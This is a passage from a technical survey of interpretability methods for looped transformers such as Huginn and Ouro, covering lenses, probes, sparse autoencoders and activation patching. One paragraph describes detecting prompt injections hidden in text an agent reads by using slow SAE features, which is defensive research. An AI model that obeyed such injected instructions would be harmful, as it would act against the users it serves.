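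On Huginn, probe accuracy rose from 33% on the first loop to 44% on the eighth. A probe trained on the first loop did as well on loops 2 to 4 as probes trained on those loops, but little could be decoded there yet. On loop 8, it was 9.3 points less accurate than the probe trained on that loop. Eight loops cover only the start of Huginn's normal run.

Ouro's stable code doesn't show whether later loops preserve an earlier assessment of an answer or derive a new one from its text.

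### Three lenses and their assumptions

A lens decodes a state with the model's own output layer, which gives every token a score, z. Three common versions are:

Logit lens: z = U·Norm(h)

Tuned lens: z = U·Norm(Wₜ·h + bₜ)

Coda lens: z = U·Norm(C(Norm(h)))

U is the model's output matrix, and Norm is the rescaling the model applies before U. Wₜ and bₜ are a matrix and a shift fitted separately at each depth t, and C is Huginn's two final layers.

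The logit lens assumes that an intermediate state already uses the code of the final output. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses it for that reason, to measure how close each state is to one from which the answer can be read directly. The tuned lens assumes that the code differs from the final one by at most a linear map and a shift, which researchers normally fit to predict the model's final output. The coda lens assumes that the state resembles those the coda receives after the last loop. It is the most powerful of the three, because the coda contains attention and feed-forward blocks and could finish part of the computation itself. Wang and Reid's Jacobian lens is another variant.

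The logit and coda lenses apply the same decoder on every loop, so each is like a single row of the cross-pass matrix. A tuned lens that uses a new map for each loop is more like the diagonal. If a tuned lens succeeds where the logit lens fails, the content is present in a form that the output layer can't decode.

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, measured this difference. They trained small looped models on the biographies of up to 100,000 invented people and calculated how much each decoder could recover about facts such as a person's birth city:

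readable bits = H₀ − cross-entropy

H₀ is the uncertainty before reading the state, which is 7.64 bits for 200 equally likely cities. Cross-entropy is higher when the decoder gives the correct answer a lower probability, so subtracting it from H₀ gives 0 for uniform guessing and a negative score for confident errors. After the first loop, the models' own output layers scored between −94.1 and −1.2 bits across eight configurations. Tuned lenses scored between −0.6 and 5.3 bits after the first loop and about 8.9 after the last. In some configurations, the first loop's states already contained a good deal of information that the output layer couldn't decode.

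Massoli and colleagues fitted their lenses to the correct answers, not to the model's final output, so a lens might have learned the facts itself. To check, they fitted the lenses on 60% of the people and tested them on another 35%, whose biographies were in the model's training data but not the lenses'. Average scores fell by less than 0.71 bits. On the remaining 5%, who were in neither training set, the lenses did worse than guessing. Together, these results show that the lenses were mostly decoding what the model had stored.

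The timing also depended on training. When the team added a loss at every loop and gave each loop its own normalisation before the output layer, the output layer recovered almost 8.9 bits after the first loop. Ouro's training may have made content readable early in the same way.

### The search for intermediate results in Huginn

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu and colleagues looked for hidden reasoning in Huginn by giving it problems such as (9 + 8) × 2. The prompt instructed the model to give only the answer and included four examples of doing so. Huginn ran 16 loops, and after every layer they applied the logit and coda lenses to the last position in the prompt. The model answered only 19% of the 2,000 questions correctly.

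The output of both lenses depended heavily on the layer. On 100 questions, the logit lens mostly produced numbers from the first three layers of the core and almost none from the fourth. With the coda lens, nearly all of the top candidates from the fourth layer were the beginnings of numbers, but virtually none from the first two layers were. In one case, the logit lens decoded a fourth-layer state as words including "unity", "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens decoded the same state as 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2.

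Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer is unusual because its output feeds both the next loop and the coda. The coda's success at reading that layer is also consistent with its training, in which it received only the fourth layer's output. One lens's results plotted across all the layers would rise and fall even if the content stayed the same.

The team tracked intermediate results on 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, all with different single digits as the intermediate and final results. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the model should reach 6 before 7. They applied the logit lens at the third layer and the coda lens at the fourth, where each gave its most readable results. If Huginn worked in steps, the intermediate digit should have climbed the list of likely tokens before the final answer did. Instead, both climbed quickly in the first few loops, and the final answer generally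 ranked higher. In most examples the two swapped ranks around the sixth loop. The team thought this might reflect a re-evaluation of the answer but didn't investigate it.

As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, the lenses may have missed such reasoning. The test would have missed an intermediate result that was stored at an earlier position, such as the closing bracket, or encoded differently from the output. Some of these sums may also be easy enough to recall without any intermediate step.

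Trained probes have found intermediate results that a lens misses, though in much smaller models. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained looped transformers to follow a chain of links between 16 numbered nodes. The prompt listed the links in shuffled order, then gave a starting node and the number of steps to take. In most training runs, probes found the nodes in order, about one per loop when the model had enough loops. The logit lens tracked every step in only one run for each number of loops.

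The two methods also gave different results for retention. In a model with eight loops, the output layer never gave more than 10% probability to nodes the model had already passed, but probes could still read a passed node for about two more loops. Sesodia and colleagues think the choice of decoder may partly explain the weak evidence in Huginn, along with differences in training and task. Because they trained a new probe at every depth, their results don't show whether a passed node stays in the same code.

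### Checking the probe itself

A powerful enough probe can learn a task that the network never represented. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. Their real task was to predict a word's part of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then calculated:

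selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 units could memorise almost anything. Selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently from accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Comparing raw accuracy between loops could mislead in the same way.

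*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks, that a representation can't contain the information needed for a random task. Hewitt and Liang's random labels depend only on the word, which a hidden state usually encodes. The paper tested a method that scored 74.5% on random labels. This made the method look unselective, although another test in the same paper suggested it was selective.

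Controls test different things depending on which labels they randomise. Sesodia and colleagues shuffled the labels of individual examples, so no rule could carry over to new prompts. Their control therefore mainly checks the chance level, whereas Hewitt and Liang's tests how much a probe can memorise.

Probes trained on data pooled from several passes need a different control, because some content is more common on later passes and a probe could succeed just by identifying the pass. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem in written reasoning. Its probes predicted whether patching in a state from a chain of reasoning would succeed, and states from early in the chain succeeded more often. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe could predict the labels only by identifying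 the position. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other. The same controls could be used on a looped model, with the loop number in place of the position.

### Why readable content may go unused

Even a selective probe may read content that is merely left over in the residual stream. This may be true of the passed nodes in Sesodia and colleagues' models, since probes could still read them after the output layer had stopped responding to them.

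A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the computation. Kirin trained another probe to predict, from the first 48 tokens of Ouro's reasoning on logic questions, whether the final answer would be right. Given one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of pairs. A separate language model given only the text reached 72%, so much of the information was already in the text. Kirin also added probe-derived directions to Ouro's hidden state. This changed the outputs but didn't shift the success rate as intended. These trials used weak edits and as few as six tasks, so stronger edits might still work.

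Content can also be readable in a form that the next loop handles badly. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo et al., 2026) trained a two-loop transformer on symbolic versions of facts such as "Alice's son is Bob" and "Bob's wife is Carol", then asked it for the wife of Alice's son. After the first loop, the logit lens gave the correct middle person (Bob, in this example) a probability of 1.000. The model still answered only 71.1% of new questions correctly when they involved people from its two-step training questions, and 8.3% when it had learned about the people only through single facts.

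The lens decodes Bob if his token scores well above every other token, which can happen even when most of the state points in other directions. The cosine similarity between the state and Bob's token vector was only about 0.3. The first loop received clean token vectors, but the second had to process this noisier state with the same weights. Fu and colleagues then blended the decoded person's token vector into the state between the loops, without retraining the model. A 10% blend raised accuracy on the harder questions from 8.3% to 25.9%, and a blend of about half brought it close to 100% on both sets of questions. The second loop could complete the reasoning once Bob's representation was closer to the token vectors it handled well.

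## Do the same learned features return on later passes?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features from unlabelled hidden states, so it can find recurring content that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe can find only content that researchers have chosen and labelled in advance. Researchers can train an SAE on states from several passes and check whether a feature that is active on one pass is active again on the next.

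### From a hidden state to a sparse code

A network may represent more features than its hidden state has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Some feature directions must then overlap. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a readout along one direction also picks up any overlapping features that are active on the same input. SAEs are designed to separate these features, on the assumption that only a few are active at once.

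An encoder first turns the hidden state x into a list of feature activations, f, which is usually much longer than x but consists mostly of zeros. A decoder then tries to rebuild the state from that list:

f = TopK(ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

The matrices W and the shifts b are learned. ReLU sets negative values to 0, and TopK keeps only the k largest values. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. If only features 12 and 407 are active, with activations 3 and 0.5, the rebuilt state is 3 times the direction of feature 12 plus 0.5 times the direction of feature 407, plus the shift.

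Training reduces the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². SAEs without TopK also need a penalty on activity:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α·(f₁ + f₂ + …)

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the first term of the loss prevents the encoder from producing sparse labels that don't preserve the state, and the second prevents it from using many small activations on every example. The loss doesn't measure what a feature means, so researchers have to work that out afterwards, usually from the inputs that activate the feature most.

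### One dictionary for every pass

If researchers train a separate SAE on each loop of a looped model, feature 12 on the first loop has no connection with feature 12 on the second, because the order of an SAE's features is arbitrary. Matching features by direction is also unreliable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs trained on the same layers from five different random starts shared only some of their features. A feature might therefore lack a match on the next loop because of randomness in SAE training.

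Training one dictionary on all the passes avoids having to match features between separate dictionaries. *SharedSAE* (2026) trained a shared dictionary on four different language models, rather than on repeated passes, and it aligned the models' activations better than matching features after training did.

The simplest version treats the state from each pass as a separate training example for one ordinary SAE. A crosscoder instead combines the states from all passes into a single code and rebuilds each pass with its own decoder:

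f = ReLU(W_enc¹·x¹ + W_enc²·x² + … + b)

x̂ʳ = W_decʳ·f

Here r is the number of the pass. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes this design for a model's layers, but it can also be used for loops. Training pushes a feature's decoder weights towards zero wherever the feature isn't shared, as *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) explains for crosscoders that compare models. A feature with large weights for loops 2 to 4 and near-zero weights for loop 1 would therefore represent content that first appears on the second loop.

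The two designs differ when a concept changes direction between passes. Suppose it moves from axis 1 to axis 2, like the yes/no fact in the probe example. A crosscoder can represent it perfectly with one feature, because the feature has a separate direction for each pass. A feature in a shared SAE has only one direction, so the SAE must use either two features or a single diagonal one, which leaves half of the concept's squared length unexplained on each pass.

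| | Shared SAE | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the encoder | One pass at a time | All passes together |
| Feature activations | Separate for each pass | One set for all passes |
| Direction of a feature | The same on every pass | Can differ between passes |
| Concept that changes direction | Usually two features | Can be one feature |

A recurring feature in a shared SAE is therefore better evidence of a common code. To draw the same conclusion from a crosscoder, researchers would also need to compare the feature's directions on different passes. Barez and colleagues note that crosscoders can help separate features that persist unchanged from those that later layers modify. But a crosscoder gives each feature one activation for the whole run, so it can't show on which loop the feature became active for a particular input. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) began with a design of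 this kind in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* and abandoned it largely for that reason.

### Common across layers, brief for each token

Lawson's team instead trained a single SAE on all the layers of an ordinary transformer, mainly using Pythia models. These layers don't share weights, so the experiment tests whether features recur across different layers, not across repeated passes through the same layers. Each SAE processed a billion tokens of text, with the state after each layer as a separate example. In the main set-up, the SAE had 64 times as many features as the state had dimensions, and at most 32 features could be active at once. The SAEs left 8–11% of the variance in the Pythia states unexplained and performed about as well as SAEs trained on single layers.

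Over a large sample of text, most features were active at several layers, but on a single prompt, a feature's activity was mostly confined to one layer. The team had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream preserves information by default.

Lawson and colleagues measured this by calculating the variance of the layer number, weighting each layer by how active a feature was there. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 4 for one word and, equally strongly, only at layer 10 for another. The variance is 0 for each word alone but 9 for the two together. The team made two comparisons over 10 million tokens.

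| Comparison of average variances | Result |
|---|---|
| One feature over all tokens, as a share of the variance over all features | 54–88% |
| One feature on one token, as a share of its variance over all tokens | About 1–10% |

These percentages are shares of variance, not of features. In a 24-layer model with activity spread evenly over the layers, values of 70% and 5% would correspond to a typical spread of 5.8 layers for a feature over all tokens, but only 1.3 layers for a single token. Different layers used the same direction for different tokens, but a feature seldom stayed active through many layers for any one token.

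One possible explanation is that the content persists but changes direction from layer to layer. The team tested this by applying a tuned lens to each layer's states before the SAE encoded them. Activity for a single token became more spread out, but the first ratio fell to 37–41% and the overall pattern remained. Changes that a tuned lens can correct therefore explain only part of the result.

The SAE keeps only the top 32 features, which may also make features look shorter-lived than they are. The states grow longer through the layers, and the team rescaled them before encoding. If a state grew from length 5 to length 20, a component that stayed at length 1 would shrink from a fifth of the state's length to a twentieth. It could then drop out of the top 32 even if no layer had removed it. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) found a related problem when measuring how long features last over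 successive tokens. Ignoring one-token gaps raised the measured persistence by 10–44%, depending on the layer.

### Hypotheses in a recursive sudoku solver

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) comes closer to a looped language model because it applies the same weights repeatedly. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes it as a single two-layer network that alternately updates a latent state and an answer state. Its tasks include the difficult sudoku puzzles of Sudoku-Extreme. *Less is More* (2025), which introduced TRM, gives an example in which the answer state decodes to nearly the finished grid, but the latent state decodes to rows with repeated digits, which no solution can have. A lens would therefore miss much of what the latent state contains.

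*Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, a 2026 workshop paper, used SAEs to track TRM's feature activations on these puzzles. The network formed initial hypotheses early, and the activations then settled into roughly periodic patterns. The paper concludes that these later patterns mainly stabilised a solution and did little to refine it. Failed runs also reached a stable state, where their error stayed high, so stability did not mean that the network was approaching the right answer.

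The periodic patterns resemble the cyclic fixed points that Blayney and colleagues found in looped language models. TRM may also derive the same features again on each cycle, because its update depends on the puzzle at every step. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) describes a run that returned to the same wrong solution after its latent state was disturbed, much as toy network B recovered its old value. Changing the input could remove the wrong resting point. In the SAE study, the starting state also determined which solution a run settled on, and making several attempts with noise added to the starting answer helped the network escape bad solutions. TRM may therefore carry forward its choice of hypothesis and use the puzzle to rebuild the details.

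Searches on 6 December 2026 found no published sparse dictionary shared across the loops of Huginn, Ouro or any other looped language model. Ouro would be a natural first model to try, since Kirin's probes could be transferred among loops 2 to 4 without measurable loss. Those probes tested only for the quality of a candidate answer, and a shared dictionary could show how many other features are represented the same way across loops.

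### Features that last from token to token

An ordinary SAE encodes each token separately. *Priors in Time* (2025) points out that this implicitly treats activations at different tokens as independent, although neighbouring tokens have much in common. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) introduces an SAE that learns how long each feature lasts.

They first checked whether the features of standard SAEs persist. For each feature, they took the tokens where it was active and measured how strongly later hidden states pointed in its direction, relative to the average. In natural documents, this persistence fell slowly. According to the curve they fitted, about 41% of it would remain if the gap between the token and the later state were 16 times longer. In text assembled from sentences of different documents, only 8 or 9% would remain.

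In the new SAE, each feature j has an ordinary activation a for the current token and a running state s, from which the decoder rebuilds the model's hidden state:

s_j(t) = λ_j·s_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j)·a_j(t)

Training sets λ separately for each feature. The formula is the toy network's update with a = λ and b = 1 − λ, so a feature with λ = 0.99 keeps 37% of its running state after 100 tokens. But here the SAE performs the update, not the language model, so a running state with a high λ would fade slowly even if the content had vanished from the model.

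Luo and colleagues therefore compared the learned values with the model's own hidden states. They divided the features into five groups by λ, and features in the groups with higher values also persisted longer in the hidden states. They trained these SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M and one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Most features were fast and only a few were slow. The SAEs explained 93% of the variance in Pythia's states and 73% in Gemma's, about the same as standard SAEs.

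The team then tested the slow features on prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Gemma processed records of another model acting as an agent, some of which contained injections. The team trained a probe to detect injections at the end of the suspect text, then tested it up to 350 tokens later. The probe remained more reliable when it used the slowest 1% of features, while its accuracy fell towards chance when it used the fastest half.

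Luo and colleagues think the SAE's running state and renewed activation of the same features both contributed to this. Neither shows that Gemma's hidden state carried the signal from token to token, because attention could have retrieved it from the original text. The team also added a direction built from slow features to Gemma's hidden state at the final token. This shifted Gemma's answer about whether an injection had occurred, but it doesn't show how the signal would normally reach that token.

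### What a recurring feature can prove

When a feature in a shared SAE is active on two passes, the same direction helps reconstruct both states. This is evidence of a common code, provided the feature represents the same thing each time. But one feature can merge two kinds of content, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate features that always occur together. In the currency riddle, a feature might respond to footwear on the first pass and to Italy on the second. Researchers can check for this by comparing the inputs that activate the feature on each pass.

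Shi and colleagues warn that an SAE can score well while splitting one feature of the network into several. This can cause the opposite error: if one part is active on the first loop and another on the second, the content will wrongly appear to have been replaced. Lawson and colleagues looked for such duplicates by comparing the directions in their dictionaries with random vectors and with noisy copies of the same vectors. They found few near-duplicates, but this check would miss a copy that pointed in a very different direction.

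Passes may also share content in the part of the state that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Lawson's SAEs left 21% of the variance unexplained in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B. An average error can hide one poorly reconstructed pass, so the error should be reported for each pass.

High overlap between passes can arise by chance if a dictionary uses few of its features. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.906 between the features active in different tasks, where 1 means identical sets. But only 50 of the 4,096 features were ever active. If each task activated a random 95% of those 50, the expected overlap would be about 0.90. The paper says that its figure may be inflated and recommends comparing it with random sets of the same size. Measures of dictionary quality need a baseline too. Shi and colleagues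 cite SAEs that scored close to fully trained ones on several tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

Even a feature that passes all these checks may be active again because the network recomputed it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a comparison network that plays the box-pushing game without keeping any state between moves, so it has to plan from scratch each time. A probe could still predict that network's moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. The same could happen in Ouro and Huginn, since Wang and Reid found that both rebuild content from loop to loop. A feature for Italy could therefore be active loop after loop in either model even if the hidden state didn't preserve it.

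## How does activation patching show that later passes use an earlier state?

Activation patching changes a hidden state to test whether the model's answer depends on it. In the currency riddle, if researchers replace a state that encodes Italy with one that encodes Japan and the model answers "yen" instead of "lira", later computation must have used what they replaced. Probes, lenses and sparse autoencoders can find Italy in a hidden state on every loop, but they can't show that the answer depends on it. Activation patching is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

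### Running and scoring a patch

*PatchLens* (2026) explains the procedure with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Let the first be the donor and the second the recipient. In a looped model, the steps are:

1. Run the donor prompt and store its hidden states, labelled by loop, layer and position.
2. Run the recipient prompt and record its normal output.
3. Run the recipient again up to a chosen loop, layer and position, replace the state there with the donor's, and let the model finish.
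4. Compare the patched output with the other two.

If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the donor's state was enough to cause that change in the recipient's context. Researchers often measure the move with a logit difference, which here is the model's raw score for Paris minus its score for Rome. To compare results across prompts, they can convert it into a share of the largest change they would expect:

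recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The clean score comes from the donor run and the corrupted score from the normal recipient run. If the clean score is 4, the corrupted score is −2 and the patched score is 2.5, recovery is 4.5/6 = 0.75. This doesn't mean the state holds three quarters of the relevant information, because patching some other state might also recover 0.75. The measure is also unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close together, because the denominator is then small.

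The choice of score can change which states look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 XL while it recalled facts, and calculated a ratio for how strongly the effect was concentrated on the last token of the subject. When the researchers corrupted the prompt by replacing words, the ratio was 4.33 with the answer's probability as the score and 1.22 with the logit difference. With random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, respectively.

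### Another input, another pass or another position

The donor state can differ from the state it replaces in three ways, and *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) uses them to test different claims.

| Source of the donor state | What the patch tests |
|---|---|
| Another input, same loop and position | Whether later computation uses the content of the state |
| Same input and position, another loop | Whether states from different loops have the same effect |
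| Another position | Whether the model can use the content in a new place |

Liang and colleagues trained small looped models to start from an entity and apply a list of relations in order, as in "the employer of Alice's mother". One design receives the input again on every loop. It usually applies one relation per loop and holds the current entity at the position of a final marker. The researchers replaced the state at that marker with the state from another example on the same loop. The model then applied the original example's next relation to the other example's entity in 100% of cases at the fifth relation and 95.2% at the fourteenth, although training had covered at most eleven relations in a row. So the model used the entity already held in its state, even though it received the input again on every loop.

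The team also patched states between loops of the same example. When they replaced the state of the relation the model had just used with its state from one loop earlier, the model applied that relation again. When they replaced the next relation's state with its state from a later loop, the model skipped that relation. These patches had the predicted effect in every case on short inputs and in 91.5% and 93.1% of cases on longer ones. The relation token was the same throughout, so its state must also have reflected whether the model had already used the relation. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) transfers attention queries between loops of the same prompt in Ouro, with queries from other examples as a control.

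For the third kind of patch, Liang and colleagues used a second design, which receives the input only once and stores each intermediate entity at the position of the relation that produced it. They copied the second entity of a chain to position 12. At the next position, the entity reached by applying that position's relation to the copied entity had a peak probability of 0.336, compared with 0.037 for the entity that had followed in the original chain. The model could therefore use the copied entity in a new place, though with limited confidence.

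### Predicting a specific wrong answer

A patch can change the output simply by damaging the computation, as random noise would, so a wrong answer after a patch is weak evidence about what the state encodes. The evidence is much stronger if the model gives the specific wrong answer that researchers predicted in advance. With 200 possible entities, a damaged model that guessed at random would give the predicted answer only 0.5% of the time.

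In their second design, Liang and colleagues tested such predictions on 64 fourteen-step chains, using a donor with a different starting entity but the same relations. After they patched position 5, the model's output layer decoded the predicted entity at the next position in 90.6% of cases, and the final answer matched the prediction in 73.4%. The change therefore usually carried through the rest of the chain, although some runs lost it along the way.

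The prediction must also differ from the recipient's answer without the patch. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* scores only such cases, so if the patch has no effect, the run counts as a failure.

Even when a patch has the predicted effect, two explanations can remain. Sesodia and colleagues tested models that followed links between numbered nodes, using donors with the same links but a different starting node. Two of the three models in their main test always gave the donor's answer once the researchers patched after the second loop. The third did so once they patched after the sixth. The models might have continued from the donor's current node, or the donor's state might already have contained information about its final answer.

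Patching in a state from a donor prompt with different links can separate these explanations. If the state records only the current node, the model should take its remaining steps along the recipient's links and end at a node that neither prompt would normally lead to. This happened more often than chance in only one of five models, and in at most 19% of cases. The patched state therefore did not work as a record of the current node that the model could combine with new links.

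### Chains of stored facts

In Sesodia's task, the prompt contains all the links. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to store the links in their weights. A prompt gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model has to name the final entity without writing down the ones in between. The models repeat a block of four layers and have no input injection.

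The first experiment used two-step questions. About 5% of the facts appeared in training only on their own, never in a two-step question. Looped models learned to combine these facts, but ordinary transformers never did. An ordinary transformer may store a fact only in its early layers, which have already run by the time the model needs the fact for the second step. A looped model runs the same layers again, so it can retrieve the fact then.

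To test whether the second loop used the result of the first, Kohli and colleagues corrupted the part of the prompt that identifies the intermediate entity. They then restored the uncorrupted state at the position of the first relation. Restoring it after any of the four layers in the first loop helped recover the final answer.

A second experiment used longer chains, with 200 entities and 10 relations. Training added longer questions only after the model reached 95% accuracy on the current length. A model trained with six loops learned chains of up to 13 steps, and one trained with eight learned chains of up to 16. With extra loops at test time, the first could solve chains of up to 17 steps and the second up to 24. Too many loops made the answers worse.

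Patching also showed that one apparent success was false. In an earlier version of the task, models trained on chains of up to 40 steps seemed to solve chains of 80. Kohli and colleagues took a 60-step example and replaced its states one at a time with those from a random example. Replacing the states at the last few relations had the largest effects, because the models were guessing the answer from the end of the list. This could work because several entities could lead to the same next entity, so paths from many starting points merged and the early steps hardly mattered. The team therefore rebuilt the data so that each relation maps different entities to different entities, which keeps the paths separate.

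### When stored facts become readable

Massoli and colleagues ran the most detailed patching study of these models. They first used their measure of readable bits to find how many loops simple recall takes. Models that had memorised more people's biographies needed more loops before the facts became readable, even though their final scores were almost identical.

| People memorised | Loops to reach 95% of the final score, 4-loop models | 8-loop models |
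|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 50,000 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 3.8 | 6.7 |

The models with eight loops took almost twice as many loops to recall the same facts. Retrieval therefore doesn't take a fixed number of loops, and a fact may be readable on the second loop in one model but not in another. Facts became readable much later in ordinary transformers with the same width and total number of layer applications. Those models reached half their final score 81–88% of the way through the network, compared with 23–65% for the looped models.

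States for different people were already distinct after the first loop, and differences related to the correct answer developed later. In a chain of facts, each answer is the starting point for the next step. Massoli and colleagues trained probes on Kohli's models and found that the intermediate entities became readable in the order of the chain. In the six-loop model, earlier entities remained readable after later ones appeared, but they faded in a model trained with a varying number of loops.

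### Redirecting a ten-step chain

Massoli and colleagues then patched the six-loop model on ten-step chains not seen in training. At the start of each loop, they located the frontier, the furthest entity up to which the probes could confidently decode the whole chain. It was usually the first entity before loop 2, the third before loop 3, the fifth or sixth before loop 4 and the eighth before loop 5. The donor had a different entity at the same frontier position, and its remaining relations matched the recipient's.

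They replaced only the part of the state that the probe associated with entities:

h′ = h + P·(h_donor − h)

Here h is the recipient's state and P keeps only the directions that help the probe distinguish entities, which span 199 of the state's 768 dimensions. The rest of the state and the states at all other positions stayed the same.

When the patch was applied at loops 2 to 4, probes one loop later decoded the next two entities of the donor's chain in 81–98% of cases and the third in 31–71%. The fourth was essentially unaffected, so the change spread along the chain by a few steps per loop. The table shows how often the final answer matched the one predicted from the donor.

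| Loop patched | Entity part | Whole state | Random part of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 97.2% | 98.4% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 94.3% | 96.2% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 79.1% | 84.3% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 92.4% | 20.8% |

The random patches matched the entity patches in donors, number of dimensions and amount of change. They had much less effect from loop 2 onwards, so the result depends on which directions the researchers replaced. On loop 1, the model had not yet computed any entity, and the patch only altered the vector for the starting entity. Half of the random patches redirected the answer on that loop, so the loop 1 row is weak evidence about intermediate results.

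The timing helps rule out that the patch delivered a finished answer. After patches at loops 1 to 4, the model output the predicted answer in at most 0.4% of cases before loop 5, but in 77.3–97.9% at loop 5. The model apparently continued the chain from the new entity.

The states at earlier positions still belonged to the recipient's chain, so later loops could have used them to derive the original entity again, but in most cases they did not.

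### The same entity by another route

A state might encode both an entity and how the model reached it. Massoli and colleagues therefore looked for donors that reached the same frontier entity as the recipient through different relations. The donor and recipient had the same remaining relations, so a patch should leave the answer unchanged if later loops use only the entity.

The model kept its original answer in 99.57–99.87% of cases when the researchers replaced the entity part, and in 98.33–99.52% when they replaced the whole state. The later loops could continue from the entity's representation regardless of which relations had produced it. The test also shows that transferring a state from another run does little harm by itself. Earlier patches that put a different entity at the same position changed the answer, which rules out the possibility that the model kept its answer because it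 ignored that position.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had used a similar control on two-step questions in an ordinary eight-layer transformer, in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They replaced the intermediate entity's state with one for the same entity from a different fact. To make sure the answer wasn't already stored elsewhere, they also replaced the second relation's state with one from a question with a different answer. Random noise at the patched position reduced performance, which showed that the model needed the state there. The swaps usually failed early in training but began to succeed as the model learned to answer new two-step questions, so the model seems to acquire a common representation of each entity during training.

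In Massoli's control, the donor and recipient states came from the same loop, so it doesn't show that a state from loop 2 would work on loop 4. Liang and colleagues found that an entity can become almost unusable after further loops even though a lens still decodes it. All of Massoli's patching results also come from one trained model, because the three repetitions changed the test questions and donors but not the weights.

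### Faults and remedies

#### Extra content in the patched state

Liang and colleagues warn that replacing a whole state can transfer context and information about the computation's progress along with the entity. Replacing only part of the state reduces this problem. In Massoli's study, replacing only the entity part, a quarter of the dimensions, worked nearly as well as replacing the whole state, but that part could still carry other information. The team therefore also chose donors whose states differed as little as possible from the recipient's outside those dimensions, which changed the success rate by at most 0.8 percentage points. The same-entity control addresses another part of the problem by varying the route while keeping the entity fixed.

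#### Unnatural states

A patched state may combine values that never occur together in a normal run. Copying a whole state from a real run avoids this within the vector, but the vector may still be unusual in its new surroundings. Replacing only some directions creates a mixture that may match neither run. Specific predictions and same-entity donors help, because a model merely disrupted by a strange state should fail both tests. Keeping the change small is less reassuring, because a patch can have a misleading effect even when it is no larger than the natural difference between two states (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026).

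#### Dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) identified one way this can happen. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is +1 or −1 depending on the content, but it doesn't affect anything later in the network. The second is always 0, although changing it would affect later layers. The donor's state is (1, 0) and the recipient's is (−1, 0).

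Replacing the whole state leaves the second coordinate at 0, so the output stays the same. If researchers instead replace only the part of the state that lies along the diagonal, the result is different. The difference between the states is (2, 0), and its diagonal part is (1, 1), which turns the recipient's state into (0, 1). This changes the second coordinate and therefore the output, even though the network does not normally use that coordinate to transmit the content.

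Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on a task of choosing between two names. Patching one direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching that layer's entire activation increased it by 8%.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) argues that such effects can still be meaningful. A useful check is to compare the results with those from patching the whole state at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated also had a larger effect than the whole state, so a larger effect suggests an illusion but doesn't prove one. Massoli's entity patches never did better than whole-state patches, so they show no sign of this particular problem.

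#### Compensation by other components

*PatchLens* suggests that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. The output may also stay the same because the model has a second copy of that information or because later components repair the change. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) used patching to study how language models recover from corrupted inputs and found that a small subset of positions accounted for most of the repair.

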